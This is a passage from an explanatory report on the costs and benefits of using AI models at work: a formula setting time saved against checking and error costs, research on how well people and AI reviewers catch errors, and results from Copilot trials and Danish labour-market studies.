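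Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the survey, and those with the most to complain about may have been more likely to respond. Nearly all of them work between English and French, for which machine translation is good. Judging by the answers, translators have probably lost work, but the answers include no rates, word counts or incomes, so the loss can't be measured from them.

Fewer new translators may also enter the profession. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements, 13 were no longer willing to do so because of AI and ten were less willing. Post-editors need to be able to translate the text themselves, so clients who rely on post-editing also depend on that training.

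### Translators' objections and clients' reasons

Translators' objections go beyond pay. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, describe fears of becoming mere correctors of machine text, with less creative freedom and less sense that the text is their own. They interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who use generative AI, most of them working between English and Chinese. Heavy reliance on AI tended to weaken translators' professional identity, especially when they used it for expert work.

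Many translators nevertheless choose to use these tools. In Mao and Zheng's survey, 79% considered skill with generative AI part of a translator's competence, but Mao and Zheng excluded 84 people who did not use generative AI, so the strongest opponents are missing from that figure. In the Quebec survey, which was open to everyone, 44% had mixed feelings about AI, the most common attitude.

Clients use machine translation mostly to save time and money. In Merali's experiment, running the models for nearly 1,400 translations cost less than a dollar. A charity that needs a leaflet in eight languages by tomorrow may be unable to get a professional translation at any price it can afford. By contrast, a company that was already paying for good translations saves money partly by shifting the risk of undetected errors to its readers. Whether it also saves at the translator's expense depends on the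 rate it offers for post-editing.

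## Deciding whether to use a model: checking time, error costs and workplace trials

To decide whether to use a model for a summary, a letter or a set of labels, an office can compare the time the model saves with the harm its errors do, much as a client does for a translation. If the office expresses both in minutes, the decision takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The calculation for one document

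Net gain = time by hand − (prompting + checking + expected fixing) − (extra share of errors that slip through × cost of one)

People also make errors without a model, so only the extra errors count. The harm from an error is the time someone later spends correcting it, plus any other harm the office is willing to express in minutes.

Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to summarise a report by hand, and 2% of these summaries contain an error that matters. With a model, the employee spends 2 minutes writing the prompt and 8 checking the draft. The model makes an error in 20% of drafts. The employee catches 80% of these errors and fixes each in 5 minutes.

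- Expected fixing: 0.20 × 0.80 × 5 = 0.8 minutes
- Time saved: 30 − (2 + 8 + 0.8) = 19.2 minutes
- Errors that slip through: 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, or 2 percentage points more than by hand
- Net gain if a missed error costs 60 minutes: 19.2 − 0.02 × 60 = 18 minutes

The gain falls to zero when a missed error leads to 960 minutes of lost time (19.2 / 0.02), about two working days, and is negative above that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it alongside any claim about saved time. An office may not know exactly how much time a missed error wastes, but it can usually say whether it is more or less than two days.

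When someone skips a check, the missed error usually harms someone else, such as a colleague who builds a budget on the wrong figure, and the harm may not appear for weeks. A record of how long each summary took leaves out this harm, so it will make the employee who checks least carefully look the most productive.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The employee could also send the draft unread, or spend 15 minutes on a closer check that catches 95% of the errors.

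| Checking | Total time with the model | Summaries with a missed error | Gain if a missed error costs 60 minutes | Gain if it costs 960 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 20% | 17 minutes | −145 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 4% | 18 minutes | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 1% | 13 minutes | 22 minutes |

Checking hardly affects whether the model is worth using if errors have only minor consequences. When the consequences are serious, the longer check makes the model worth using again, because the checked summaries then contain fewer errors than those written by hand. Longer checking is therefore worth trying before giving up the model. But it helps only if the checker finds more errors in the extra time, and 15 minutes may not be enough to find omissions.

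Checking a random quarter of the drafts is a poor compromise. At 60 minutes per missed error, the average gain is 17.4 minutes, compared with 17.2 for checking nothing and 18 for checking everything. Selective checking works better if the office can tell which drafts are risky. Suppose a quarter of the reports are full of figures, and half of the drafts for those reports contain an error, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 20%, but checking only the drafts with many figures raises the average gain to about 21 minutes.

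The office can use random checks to find out whether it can stop checking. If a thorough check of *n* random drafts finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. In the example, the 8-minute check stops being worthwhile at an error rate below 18% if a missed error loses the office 60 minutes, and below about 1% if it loses 960. By the method Lijo describes, the office would need about 15 clean drafts in a row in the first case and about 285 in the second. A check that misses a fifth of the errors isn't thorough enough for this purpose.

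A second model can check the draft before the employee does. Suppose it finds 60% of the errors and the employee spends a minute reading its comments. If the errors it misses are unrelated to those the employee misses, only 1.6% of summaries still contain an error. The gain is then about 18 minutes at the lower error cost, almost the same as without the second model, and 22 minutes at the higher one. If the second model finds only errors the employee would have caught, the office loses a minute per summary.

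For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71 of the errors and all the systems together found 93, so different systems do find different errors. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms. In the example, spending 20 seconds per summary dismissing false alarms would cancel the benefit of the second model when errors matter little.

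### How well people catch errors in fluent text

The 80% catch rate is probably the hardest number in the calculation for an office to estimate. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found that about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked output at least some of the time. But a person who only glances at a draft can truthfully report having checked it, and the researchers note that there has been little research on how people check in everyday use.

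The material people use to check a model's answers affects how well they spot errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked participants to judge whether a model's answers about a document were right, using either the whole document, passages that a search program had retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a model. Participants checked faster with the passages or the explanation than with the whole document, and they remained confident. But those who read the explanations accepted more of the model's answers and became worse at spotting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were the better compromise for simple questions, while the whole document may be better for complex ones. An employee who asks a model "Are you sure?" gets something like the explanation, but can reach the relevant passages by following pointers to the source text.

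In other experiments, researchers plant errors and observe how people respond. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several. One mixed invented answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz, and another recorded whether people copied, edited or corrected text containing invented source content.

One of the few figures for the effect of human checking comes from medical notes. According to the review *For the record*, human correction reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Errors in a language model's fluent text are probably harder to spot than speech recognition errors, which often leave a word that makes no sense in its sentence.

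People can also fail to notice that a task is too hard for the model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. Lijo reports that consultants with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The experiment dates from 2023, and a current model might solve the problem, but other tasks will still look easier for a model than they are.

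Lijo explains such results with a mathematical model of checking in which each further minute finds fewer errors. A person who knows the draft's true error rate stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. If a better model then makes fewer errors, this person checks less, and just as many errors get through as before, until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Someone who overestimates the model stops too early. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. A person who thinks a fairly unreliable model makes only a tenth of the errors it actually makes will appear to save about 12 minutes per document, but will lose about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

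Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers checking briefs with nine figures from company filings. When told the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, especially if a mistake has embarrassed them before.

### Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Across a whole job, employees use an assistant for many kinds of text, including some it doesn't help with. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half received Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months, and Microsoft's software logs recorded both groups' activity.

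Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot most often in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose.

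The researchers' explanation is that workers can change how they handle their own inbox, but can't shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement. This is consistent with the typical participant having only one close colleague with Copilot at the time.

The 3.6 hours may be too high. The calculation attributes the entire saving to regular users, although occasional users probably saved some time too. The logs also count short gaps between emails as email time, so someone who starts reading messages in batches will appear to spend less time on email even if the reading takes as long as before. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft. The logs don't record what people wrote, so the trial can't show whether the emails got better or worse.

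In the UK, 20,000 government employees had access to Copilot from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey in which users chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and only 7,115 people responded. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes.

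The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was more sceptical. During one week in November 2024, 300 staff kept usable diaries of what they did with Copilot and how long each task would have taken without it. The evaluators counted time spent on a task as lost if the person didn't use the output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after both adjustments |
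|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |

The second adjustment is strict because it counts meeting minutes that nobody would otherwise have written as wasted time, even though they can still be useful.

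The department also watched 11 people at work, about half of them using Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

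The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though they had collected little data on productivity. During the pilot, 22% of the diary keepers remembered seeing false information presented as fact, and 43% said they had seen none. Those who reported none may have had easier tasks, or may have missed the errors.

A 2026 follow-up, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, added a comparison group. It compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users in early 2025. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the evaluation had no measurements from before the trial. The estimate is also hard to interpret, because the report gives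 larger savings for two single tasks, 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails. The 19 minutes may be an average across the eight tasks in the survey rather than a daily total.

### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If assistants save workers this much time, their pay or hours might change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours up to June 2024. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, such as accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. However, their earnings and recorded hours had not changed compared with those of similar non-users, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

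The revision, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), has data up to December 2024. It again found no effect and ruled out any larger than 2%. The same was true for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed relative to others, including for people early in their careers.

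Work had changed more than pay. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. At workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17% of users had entirely new tasks because of chatbots. Checking quality and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, so part of the checking time in the net-gain formula had become a separate task. Teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly dealing with their pupils' use of AI.

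### Why the results differ

Converted to minutes per working day, the estimates of saved time are closer together than the reports' conclusions suggest.

| Study | How it measured time | Minutes saved per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Software logs, email only, everyone with access | 16 |
| Government Digital Service | Users' own estimates | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, after both adjustments | about 25 |
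| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users' own estimates | about 12, in a 37-hour week |

The third figure combines the department's adjusted saving for each task with the number of times people reported that task. The sceptical evaluation therefore implies nearly the same saving as the enthusiastic one. It was sceptical because of its finding on productivity, which the 26-minute estimate does not measure.

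Recorded hours are a poor test of whether the time savings are real, because an employee who finishes a report early usually starts another task rather than go home. Pay is also a poor test. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay, so a 2.8% gain would raise pay by at most 0.2%. The Danish results show that chatbots had not transformed pay or employment in these occupations by the end of 2024, but they don't show how much useful work people did in the time they saved.

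Controlled experiments find larger effects, such as the 40% reduction in time on Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, because participants do only the kind of task the model helps with. A person who spends a tenth of the week on such tasks and does them in 40% less time saves 4% of the week. The scribe trials also found small logged savings across a doctor's whole day.

All of these workplace data are from before spring 2025. Current assistants make fewer errors and can complete longer tasks, so the savings are probably larger now.

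Checking a model's output limits how much time the model saves. OpenAI announced that models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, using GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, according to figures Lijo cites. Even if GPT-5 had never failed, the time spent on review would have limited the gain to 3.6 times.

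### A prescribed way of working

How much workers used these tools depended heavily on their employer. In the Copilot trial, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and workers' firm predicted their use better than their previous working habits did. In Denmark, workers whose employers encouraged chatbots used them more and reported larger benefits.

A company can go beyond encouraging people and tell them exactly how to use a model. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested one prescribed method with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

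Pairs assigned the prescribed method scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others, and 27% of them produced no document, compared with 4% of the others. Many never managed to carry out the method. Of the 165 people in this group who described what they had done, 77 were unable to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended.

The method may not explain the whole difference. All the pairs with free choice worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, calculate that tiredness could explain the gap only if its effect were about three times the largest known. GPT-4o mini graded the plans and tended to give longer texts higher marks. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. But the shorter plans may really have been worse, since pairs who lost time trying to connect had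 less time to write.

Even the pairs who followed the method as intended scored lower than the pairs with free choice, though this comparison is weaker because it depends on which pairs managed to meet. A transcript of two people talking also lacks much of what they know about their department. The experiment tested the first use of one method on one short task, and staff might do better with practice. Its results give employers a reason to try a procedure with a few people before making it compulsory.

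In a second task, the same group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" before writing alone. Their average score was not significantly higher. More of them got full marks, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results, and more than half of the group submitted nothing.

### Who gains most

Less skilled people gained most in several experiments on writing and customer support, including those by Noy and Zhang and by Cruces and colleagues. Merali found a similar but less clear pattern among slower translators. In such tasks, a model can supply much of what weaker workers lack, such as a clear structure or the right phrase.

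The pattern is less reliable when the user has to judge whether the draft is right. Suppose a new employee takes 50 minutes over the summary instead of 30, makes an error in 5% of cases by hand, and catches only 40% of the model's errors. The model saves the new employee 39.6 minutes, about twice as much as the experienced colleague. But 12% of the finished summaries contain an error, 7 points more than by hand. If a missed error wastes more than roughly 410 minutes, the experienced colleague gains more from the model. Above about 570 minutes, the new employee loses time overall by using it, compared with 960 for the colleague. A manager could let new staff use the model freely for internal notes and have someone experienced check anything that goes to a client.

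The workplace studies show no simple pattern by seniority. In the cross-government survey, staff in the upper-middle grades reported saving more than 29 minutes a day, which was above the average. The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction by age, grade or previous experience with AI. Staff in legal and policy jobs there found Copilot less useful, because their work depends on exact wording and context. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others, but the statistical evidence for this is weak, because the evaluators compared many groups and some differences would appear by chance. One person with dyslexia said that Copilot had given them more confidence in writing reports.

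In Denmark, chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, especially to IT support and office work. Those who moved had faster pay growth than other workers. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs.

### Running a small trial

An office can replace the invented numbers in the formula with its own.

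1. Choose one kind of document and write down which errors matter.
2. Decide by lottery which documents people do with the model and which by hand.
3. Time each document from the moment the person receives it until they hand it over, including discarded drafts.
4. Have someone who doesn't know how each document was produced compare it with the source text and count the errors.
5. Compare the total time for the two groups. Suppose a model lengthens a ten-minute email to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute report to 70. Averaging the two percentage changes suggests that it slows work down by 10%, but the total falls from 110 minutes to 85.
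6. Plant known errors in some drafts, record how many people catch, and correct the rest before anyone uses the documents.

Such a trial needs far fewer documents to measure time than to measure errors. If the time per document has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, about ten documents in each group are usually enough to detect a saving of 19 minutes. Detecting a rise in missed errors from 2% to 4% takes more than 1,100 documents in each group, so a successful pilot with 50 documents provides very little evidence about safety. Planting errors requires far fewer documents, because 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.
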